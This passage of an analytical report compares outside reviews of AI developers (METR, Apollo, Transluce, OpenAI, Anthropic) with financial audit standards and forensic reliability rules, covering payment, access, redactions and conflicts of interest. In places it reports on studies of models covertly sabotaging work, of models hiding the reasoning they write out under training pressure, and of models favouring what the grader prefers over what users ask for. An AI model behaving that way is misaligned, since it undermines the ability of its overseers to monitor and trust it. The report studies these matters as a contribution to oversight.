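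- If the possible errors are material, meaning large enough to matter to readers, but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. This states that the accounts are sound "except for the possible effects" of the matter the auditor couldn't check.
- If the possible errors are material and pervasive, meaning that they could affect much of the accounts or are fundamental to understanding them, the auditor withdraws. If withdrawing is not practicable, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which states that the auditor gives no opinion at all.

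In either kind of report, the auditor must explain why the evidence was unavailable. An auditor who issues a disclaimer can't add a clean opinion on one part of the accounts, because readers might take it as reassurance about the rest.

These rules largely remove the need to guess the client's motives. An auditor can issue the same qualified opinion whether a fire destroyed the records or a manager locked them away, since the reader lacks the same evidence either way. The motive matters more to the auditor, who has to confront management about a limit it imposed.

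Another IAASB standard, ISAE 3000, covers assurance on subjects other than past financial statements, such as a company's emissions or security controls. It has two levels of assurance. At the higher level, which American accountants call an examination, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reach an overall conclusion about how the subject measures up against suitable criteria.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the auditor settle on a list of steps, and the auditor performs them and reports the factual results. For example, an auditor might compare 50 invoices with the delivery records and report that 48 matched. IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) states that this is not an audit or any other form of assurance. The auditor gives no opinion, and readers draw their own conclusions.

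The client has far more control over scope here, because a narrow list of steps is not a defect in the work. The auditor must label the report clearly, describe each step unambiguously, and warn that the report may not suit other purposes. It must also refuse the work if it knows that the steps are inappropriate for their stated purpose. However, an auditor can meet all these requirements and still publish accurate findings about only the safest part of a company.

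### How an AI model evaluation would be classified

In a typical evaluation of a new model, outside testers question it for several days without access to its internal workings, then report how well it performed on a set of dangerous tasks. Which accounting category applies depends on what they write. The table classifies four possible reports on whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

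| What the testers did and reported | Nearest category |
|---|---|
| They listed their steps and reported that the model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly | Agreed-upon procedures |
| They had all the evidence they needed and concluded that the model would give a novice little help | Examination with a clean conclusion |
| They reached the same conclusion but could not test the model with one laboratory design tool, and said so | Qualified conclusion |
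| They had three days with a version whose safeguards blocked most answers | Disclaimer, or refusal at the outset |

Most evaluations are closest to agreed-upon procedures, because their main result is a score, but they differ in two ways. Testers often choose their own methods, whereas in agreed-upon procedures the client accepts each step beforehand. Testers may also keep their questions secret, because publishing questions about biological weapons would be dangerous and developers could train future models on them. Buck Shlegeris therefore classes tests of dangerous capabilities as work that generates facts while concealing some of the auditor's own information. Without the questions, readers can't judge whether a score of 62 out of 100 is alarming, and an accountant would struggle to describe the test precisely enough to meet the standard for agreed-upon procedures.

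The larger difficulty is turning the score into a conclusion. If a model failed a set of tasks in five days of testing, concluding that it cannot do them requires evidence that longer testing, better methods or retraining would not have changed the result. Charnock and colleagues doubt that testers can be highly confident of this just by questioning the model. If a developer writes in its system card that outside experts tested the model and found no serious danger, it is presenting something close to agreed-upon procedures as if it were an examination.

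Reviews of a developer's whole risk report are closer to an examination, because the reviewer gives an overall judgement, as METR did when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But an examination also needs criteria that readers can look up, and no published standard defines how small a catastrophic risk must be to count as "low".

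## Payment, access and redaction in recent reviews of AI developers

Since 2025 several AI developers and auditors have published some of the terms of their usually confidential contracts. For some reviews, outsiders can now find out who paid, who decided what the reviewer would see, and what the developer could delete.

### OpenAI's contracts and the GPT-5 report

In November 2025 OpenAI published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. It offers to pay all of them. By default it gives them only models meant for public use, but it provides deeper access when it agrees that a test needs it. The excerpts mostly concern what testers may publish. One clause lets testers use their results in research papers if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy,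 but the clause does not limit approval to those grounds, so a tester could not cite it to contest a rejection made for another reason.

OpenAI also defines confidential information broadly, including the outputs of any unreleased OpenAI model and anything the tester produced with it. Another excerpt adds the terms of the agreement itself, so a tester bound by that wording would need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers that OpenAI had approved the report.

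Some researchers have more freedom under another excerpt. Most of their confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, and they may publish results from the public version of a model. After the release, they can repeat a test that gave an awkward result and publish what they find without asking permission. This doesn't help if OpenAI has already fixed the problem or never releases the model.

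In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model that year, METR disclosed that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. None of METR's other published reports had needed such approval. Readers know about the requirement only because OpenAI let METR disclose it. Lawyers can check a draft for secrets, but a communications team also looks after the company's image, so its involvement makes METR's report look less independent.

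In exchange, METR learned things that testing alone could not have shown. It sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR's conclusions depended, asked the company to confirm each one, and then published a summary of the answers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In each report, Anthropic argued that some risk was low, and METR judged that argument, so Anthropic largely set the question.

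The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on the risk that Anthropic's models would covertly work against people and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without its planned redactions, and asked METR to say publicly whether the redactions were justified. METR thought they were. The redactions were fairly small, mostly concerned how Anthropic trains its models, and were marked in the public text.

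Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist, but this time METR could not publish the answers. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact staff privately, but METR managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence about a whole company, and METR acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review.

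Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning its models write out before answering. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down certain thoughts may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had accepted the first answer would have unknowingly repeated the error.

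Exchanges like this improve a risk report, but someone who reads only the final review cannot tell whether the company argued carefully from the start or fixed a poor argument after taking advice. An earlier draft of METR's review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, in part because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

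In March 2026, METR published one review of Anthropic's February report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and another of a revised document that Anthropic had sent in response, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed (METR, 2026). In May, it did the same for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and recommended that readers use the original version (METR, 2026).

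In its original review, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". On this evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

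Anthropic's February report on automated research also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. In the pilot, Anthropic had asked METR to comment on its redactions. The February report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, which shows that a company can withhold much of its evidence without redacting any text.

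*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly lightweight exercise based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes, none of which altered the conclusions.

The three METR researchers guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. They were much less confident in its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also said examples Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

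This is a rare case in which outsiders know which way the missing evidence pointed, though they don't know whether the examples show a small lapse or a serious one. Even an honest and skilled reviewer working from the public report would have rated the monitoring too highly.

Anthropic's formal powers over METR's text and METR's rights to tell readers about those powers have both varied. The table includes METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered four developers.

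| METR publication | What METR could see | What the developer could do to the text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one employee interview | Review it before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing; checklist answers stayed private |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence from four developers | Approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed | No further redactions mattered, except where noted |
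| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Review of automated research, November 2026 | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact any non-public information | All redactions that affected the conclusions |

A veto is the most troubling of these powers, because readers cannot read a review that the developer has blocked. When a review is published, they can learn that the developer had a veto and did not use it.

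METR depended on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the *Frontier Risk Report*, rather than on a single company. According to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement, each company received a private report about its own models but had no editorial control over the public one. Offending one of four participants harms METR less than offending its only client would, but any of the four can decline to take part next time.

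METR has also run two tests of the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In the first, one METR employee spent three weeks on a subset of Anthropic's systems, and METR published the results in March 2026. The second was a three-week exercise at OpenAI for which METR and Redwood Research supplied one person each, with results published in October 2026. Neither test had enough people or time to examine everything.

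### The acceleration assessment and its missing evidence

Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for its November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at the company, but readers got unusually little of what METR found most persuasive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which its staff used mostly to analyse data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment over 11 weeks.

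Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent. It removed most of METR's key evidence, saying the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

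METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main evidence it could publish was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

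That figure depends on how one analyses the scores. Other choices gave results from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR had private evidence, unavailable to its readers, to help it decide how much weight each figure deserved. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

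Full disclosure might not have settled the question either. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also suggests that Congress ask for the full version, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's call to subpoena Anthropic.

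*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

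The public sentence was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the estimate had been 1.2, so readers could not know how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold. Anthropic has a partial defence, because its sentence was about the effect of AI alone. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration. By that guess, if the overall pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

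Anthropic also narrowed the assessment partway through, dropping METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion that Anthropic could have reacted to, although Anthropic presumably knew its own figures. The change doesn't affect the estimate of acceleration, but it means that nobody outside the company has verified how much computing power it devotes to safety.

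It is unclear whether Anthropic would have preferred a finding that its research was accelerating, since such a finding might please investors but alarm regulators. The redactions may therefore have withheld a great deal of evidence from readers without biasing the published conclusion in any particular direction.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

After Anthropic committed to embedded assessment in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment and a workspace, but kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

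OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and OpenAI's.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
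| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers; some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | METR sets priorities within that run; the two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment; no publication about internal-only models |

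Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of these agreements. OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and desks, but Transluce and its staff will take no money. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

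If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first approaches its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This appeals process resembles the rule in financial auditing that auditors should tell the board about obstacles they meet. It lets Transluce bypass a defensive manager, but not appeal to anyone outside the OpenAI organisation.

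Transluce keeps editorial control, except that OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it finds a serious problem only in such a model, it will report the problem to the committee but not to the public. Companies often use their newest models internally first, so the ban covers the models outsiders know least about.

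Anthropic's assessment gives some idea of what readers can lose under such a ban. METR was able to publish scores from some of Anthropic's internal models. Mowshowitz notes that adding these scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the underlying rate of progress had not changed.

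Apollo Research accepted a different restriction. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from inaccurate claims by a confused or resentful employee, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report if Apollo cannot verify it. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

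Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's freedom to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. In September, Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, but two months later it agreed to "scoped rules of access". Apollo may reasonably have decided that partial access was better than none, and a developer that can choose among several willing assessors has little reason to offer more.

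Critics focused on the gap between Altman's promise and these terms. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee could not discuss a concern without the company finding out.

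OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and ask OpenAI to confirm what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how to judge them. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's and plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027. Mowshowitz approves of all four choices and is glad the programme exists, since OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he thinks it clearly falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with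 independent evaluators. Mowshowitz considers that plausible.

### Ties other than fees

Several of these reviewers took no fee, but all of them depend on developers in other ways. Free computing is the easiest of these to list. If a developer stopped providing free use of its public models, donors could pay for it, but only the developer can supply a model it hasn't released.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted in the acceleration assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It still criticised the redactions, though mildly. The warning is useful, but readers can't tell from it whether METR would have been more critical if its access were not at risk.

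One member of the METR team had been discussing a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The precaution was sensible, though in such a small team one person can do a large share of the analysis. Auditors and developers value the same skills, so such offers will probably recur. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", a term that usually means a wait before someone can move between an auditor and a developer.

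Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the disclosure understates the problem, and that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it had to follow the rules for accountants. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has.

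Gyges is right that Anthropic holds the power, since it invited METR and can stop inviting it. His inference that METR cannot be a meaningful check is less secure, because METR had already said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and it said so again in October. METR cannot make Anthropic change anything, but it can make Anthropic's claims less believable, which is a weaker kind of check.

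**Equity and business partners.** Anthropic says independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Such a rule would not cover other commercial interests. Accenture, one of the evaluators Anthropic has named, is also its business partner. In December 2025 the two companies announced a venture to help large businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so Accenture has something to gain if customers trust those models.

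Goodfire's position is more unusual because OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Refusing such an offer is good evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent. But if a sale were still possible, each percentage point drop in its probability could cost Goodfire's owners up to $50 million in expected value. The actual loss would be smaller because they would keep a valuable company, but it could still be far larger than an ordinary audit fee.

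Donors can also own part of the company under review. In a social media post, Bass (2026) alleges that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, and that METR depends on organisations with a stake in Anthropic's success. He accuses METR of being in effect on Anthropic's payroll. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

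The accusation has some history behind it. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2022, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by Moskovitz, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the centre. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives at the time was married to Anthropic's president. The grants went to the centre as a whole and were much smaller than the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months of 2026.

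Even if Bass's figure is right, the direct financial incentive looks weak. Suppose that a harsh METR review cut the value of the foundation's stock by 1%, or $77 million, that the foundation gives away 5% of its wealth each year, and that a twentieth of its grants go to METR. METR would then lose about $190,000 a year. A donor's opinions could matter more than the value of its stock, since a donor that likes Anthropic may prefer to fund auditors that like it too.

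Bass also thinks the same donors profit from public fear of AI, so he seems to expect METR both to protect Anthropic and to exaggerate the danger of its products. His theory would fit a review that found Anthropic's models safe or one that found them dangerous, so METR's published reviews cannot test it unless he predicts which way METR leans.

### The FrontierMath dispute

The parties disclosed most of these ties before starting their reviews or when publishing them. One exception was OpenAI's support for FrontierMath, a mathematics test. It consists of several hundred very hard, mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch did not reveal OpenAI's support for the project until then.

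In January 2025 it became clear that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying, and that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 was announced. He accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

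A few months later Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have let its model use more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. But outsiders had only OpenAI's assurance about how it had used the answers, so they could not rule out cheating. Mathematicians who might have objected to that arrangement had no opportunity to do so.

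FrontierMath is a test, not an audit. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money affected the problems or the scoring, but it made Epoch look less independent. Since then, METR, Transluce and Apollo Research have all negotiated for the right to describe their terms, a right Epoch lacked. AEF-1, an evaluators' standard, now provides a common format for these descriptions, and Transluce plans to use it.

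### Unwelcome findings and the lack of a controlled measurement

These cases show that the conditions for sponsor bias are common in reviews of AI developers. The developer usually chooses the reviewer, controls access and reads the draft, and the reviewer hopes to be invited back. In at least two cases, readers could not see important evidence: Anthropic's withheld monitoring examples, and most of the evidence that persuaded METR that research was accelerating.

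Reviewers also published findings unfavourable to the developers that hosted them. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, and in November it thought the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz reports. Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly showed that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the system grading them prefers over what users ask for.

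Such findings rule out developers suppressing everything unfavourable, but they are much weaker evidence on whether reviews are moderately biased. If a reviewer with no ties would have published ten serious criticisms and the actual reviewer published seven, readers would see seven and might well conclude that the reviewer was fearless.

In its reviews of October 2025 and May, October and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low, but criticised some of Anthropic's reasons. The risk may really have been low each time, as METR's own tests of the models' limits suggest. The pattern could also arise because a reviewer finds it easier to criticise an argument than to reject the conclusion its host most wants. However, METR put its criticisms in its summaries, where readers would see them, which one would not expect from an auditor trying to please a client.

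Nobody has yet run an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. Comparing existing reviews can't settle the question, because whenever the terms changed, the model, the risk report and often the reviewers changed too. In Gujarat, engineers returned to measure the same chimney, but no second team has reviewed the same private evidence from a developer on different terms.

Researchers could instead copy the 2013 study of forensic experts by giving many qualified people the same file about a model, telling half that the developer had engaged them and half that a regulator had, and comparing their risk ratings. If the effect were as large as the one on the psychopathy checklist (d of 0.55 to 0.85), a study with 45 to 105 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect as small as the weakest one on the Static-99R (d of 0.14) with the same probability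 would take about 1,600 participants. That is several times the number of people who worked full time on outside safety assessment at the start of 2026.

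## How forensic reliability standards are built

Courts have long relied on experts whose work a judge or jury cannot repeat, and one side often pays those experts. Lawyers and scientists have settled on three questions about such evidence. Does the method work in general? Did the expert apply it properly in this case? Does the stated conclusion stay within what the method can support? An expert can do well on two of these and still mislead a court, as when a fingerprint examiner uses a sound method carefully but tells the jury that the match is 100% certain.

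### Daubert, Rule 702 and the PCAST report

For much of the twentieth century, many American courts admitted scientific evidence if specialists generally accepted the method behind it. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced that test in federal courts, in a case about whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects. Its ruling, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, made judges responsible for screening scientific evidence and suggested five factors for them to consider:

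- whether the method is testable, and whether anyone has tested it
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for how to carry it out
- whether specialists generally accept it

No single factor is decisive, so a judge may admit a method that does badly on one of them.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 contains the main requirements, which were tightened in December 2023. In the text published by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the party offering an expert must show that its evidence "more likely than not" meets four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the court, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect "a reliable application" of those methods to the case. The last condition previously required the expert to have "reliably applied"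 the methods. It now applies to the opinion itself, which makes it easier to exclude a conclusion that goes further than a well-run test allows.

PCAST, the group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, gave these legal requirements a scientific meaning in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). A method has foundational validity if studies by more than one group have measured its repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy and found them adequate for its intended use. Validity as applied means that the examiner can use the method reliably, did so in the case at hand, and claims no more than the studies support.

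| Question | Rule 702 | PCAST's term | In a fingerprint case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the method work in general? | Reliable principles and methods | Foundational validity | Studies have measured how often examiners wrongly declare a match |
| Did the expert apply it properly? | Reliable application to the facts | Validity as applied | The examiner has done well on realistic tests and kept notes that others can check |
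| Does the conclusion stay within the evidence? | The opinion reflects that application | Validity as applied | The examiner reports the error rate and doesn't claim certainty |

PCAST held that experience, certification, codes of ethics and agreement among practitioners could not replace a measured error rate as evidence of foundational validity.

### Measuring how often a method is wrong

Scientists can validate an objective method, such as matching DNA from a single person, by checking each step. Comparing fingerprints or bullets depends on the examiner's judgement, which nobody can check step by step. PCAST therefore called for "black-box" studies, in which researchers give many examiners samples whose true source the researchers know, and count the wrong answers. It found few that were well designed.

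| Study | Best estimate of false matches | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, another crime laboratory | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid, though its error rate is higher than many jurors would expect. It did not accept firearms analysis, because there was only one good study, and one study cannot show that a result is reproducible. Many earlier firearms studies had underestimated the rate of false matches at least a hundredfold. For bitemarks, the false match rate was typically above 10%, and examiners could not even agree whether an injury was a human bite.

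The FBI has since run a larger firearms study, in which 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) estimated the false-match rate at 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. Other researchers have questioned the data and interpretation of the recent firearms studies, which all report very low error rates.

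Who measures a method's reliability also matters. The Department of Justice, which prosecutes federal crimes, cited a 2002 FBI study to defend hair comparison as valid. In that study, FBI examiners found 80 pairs of hairs indistinguishable, but DNA tests showed that 9 of those pairs came from different people. PCAST took this episode as a reason to give such evaluations to a science agency with no stake in the outcome.

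Volunteers in black-box studies are not working for a prosecutor or a defendant, so the error rates from these studies also exclude any allegiance effect like the one in the 2013 experiment. A low error rate therefore does not guarantee good work by a retained expert.

### Proficiency tests

A method's error rate is an average across examiners who differ in accuracy. Monson and colleagues found that a small number of examiners made most of the errors. Proficiency tests are meant to identify these examiners by giving working examiners problems with known answers.

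Most firearms examiners have error rates of 1% or less on proficiency tests. Collaborative Testing Services, a major provider, designs its tests to be fairly easy for a competent examiner, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. This looks like sponsor bias, since the company depends on customers who want to pass.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) analyses the results of a 2023 test that turned out to be hard. About 280 examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun, and nearly everyone excluded it. On the other three, examiners wrongly declared a match in 161 of 840 answers, or 19%.

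Another 407 answers were "inconclusive", and the company scored these as correct because they were the most common response. Leaving them out raises the error rate to 161 of 433 definite answers, or 37%. Counting them as wrong, since the bullets came from a different gun, raises it to 68%. Whoever sets the scoring rule therefore has a lot of influence over the error rate.

Some examiners assumed that at least one bullet must match. One thought his laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers, so he chose the definite answer that seemed closest. The 19% figure is not an error rate for real cases, because nobody knows whether the test was as hard as ordinary casework. The bullets also varied between test kits, so some examiners had a harder test than others.

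People may also work differently when they know someone is testing them. The Houston Forensic Science Center addresses this by slipping mock cases into its examiners' normal work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no unsatisfactory results in 51 such cases, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. Examiners also sometimes recognised the mock cases, and the science magazine Undark (2026) reports that their results changed when they did.

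### Blind verification and sequential unmasking

In many laboratories, a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion. If the second examiner already knows that conclusion, their agreement is weak evidence that it is correct. In the 2023 test, one examiner wrongly declared a match and had a colleague verify it. The colleague knew his answer and agreed without further discussion.

A field study of European casework tested blind verification as a remedy. According to *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, the odds that two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times higher when the second did not know the first one's conclusion. For example, if examiners who know the first conclusion disagree with it in 5% of cases, those who don't know it would disagree in about 21%. Scurich and Albright point out that nobody knew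 the true answers in these cases. The study therefore shows that blind reviewers are more independent, but not that they are more often right.

Fingerprint research gives a better idea of how many errors a blind check would catch. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that when one examiner has wrongly excluded a true match, a second, independent examiner would disagree 81% of the time. The second examiner would repeat the error in the other 19% of cases, making the wrong exclusion look more reliable.

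Information irrelevant to a forensic comparison can also bias the result. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their past judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In the paper's own experiment, 149 members of the public compared a photograph of a robber with three similar-looking men whom facial recognition software had supposedly picked out. The researchers randomly labelled one man as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time and one as having served in the Coast Guard.

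Participants most often misidentified whichever man had the criminal record. In a second task with different faces, random "confidence scores" from the software changed how similar the faces seemed. On average, participants rated similarity at 4.21 out of 7 when the score was 98 and 3.20 when it was 84. But the scores did not affect whom participants finally identified. The participants were not professionals, and only 21 of them passed the planned attention check, so this experiment is weaker evidence than studies of working examiners.

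Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure that controls when examiners receive information. As *Context Management Toolbox* describes it, examiners first analyse the crime scene evidence on its own and commit to a description of it. They then see the suspect's sample, which they need, but the procedure limits how far they may revise the first analysis. They must also state a level of confidence.

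The FBI moved toward this approach after it wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a terrorist bombing in Spain. *Biased and Biasing* quotes an account that attributes the change partly to an official finding that the examiners' reasoning was circular, because Mayfield's print had influenced what they saw in the print from the scene.

Bias among forensic examiners is better documented than the benefits of limiting the case information they see. Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, found no effect from blinding examiners to case information or removing irrelevant details. One null result does not outweigh the many studies that have found bias in forensic work, but it suggests that hiding information will not help with every task.

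### English rules for paid experts

English civil courts regulate the expert's relationship with the client. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, a section of the Civil Procedure Rules, requires experts to help the court, and this duty "overrides any obligation" to whoever instructs or pays them. Experts must address their reports to the court and confirm in them that they have complied with this duty. An expert who makes a false statement without honestly believing it can face proceedings for contempt of court.

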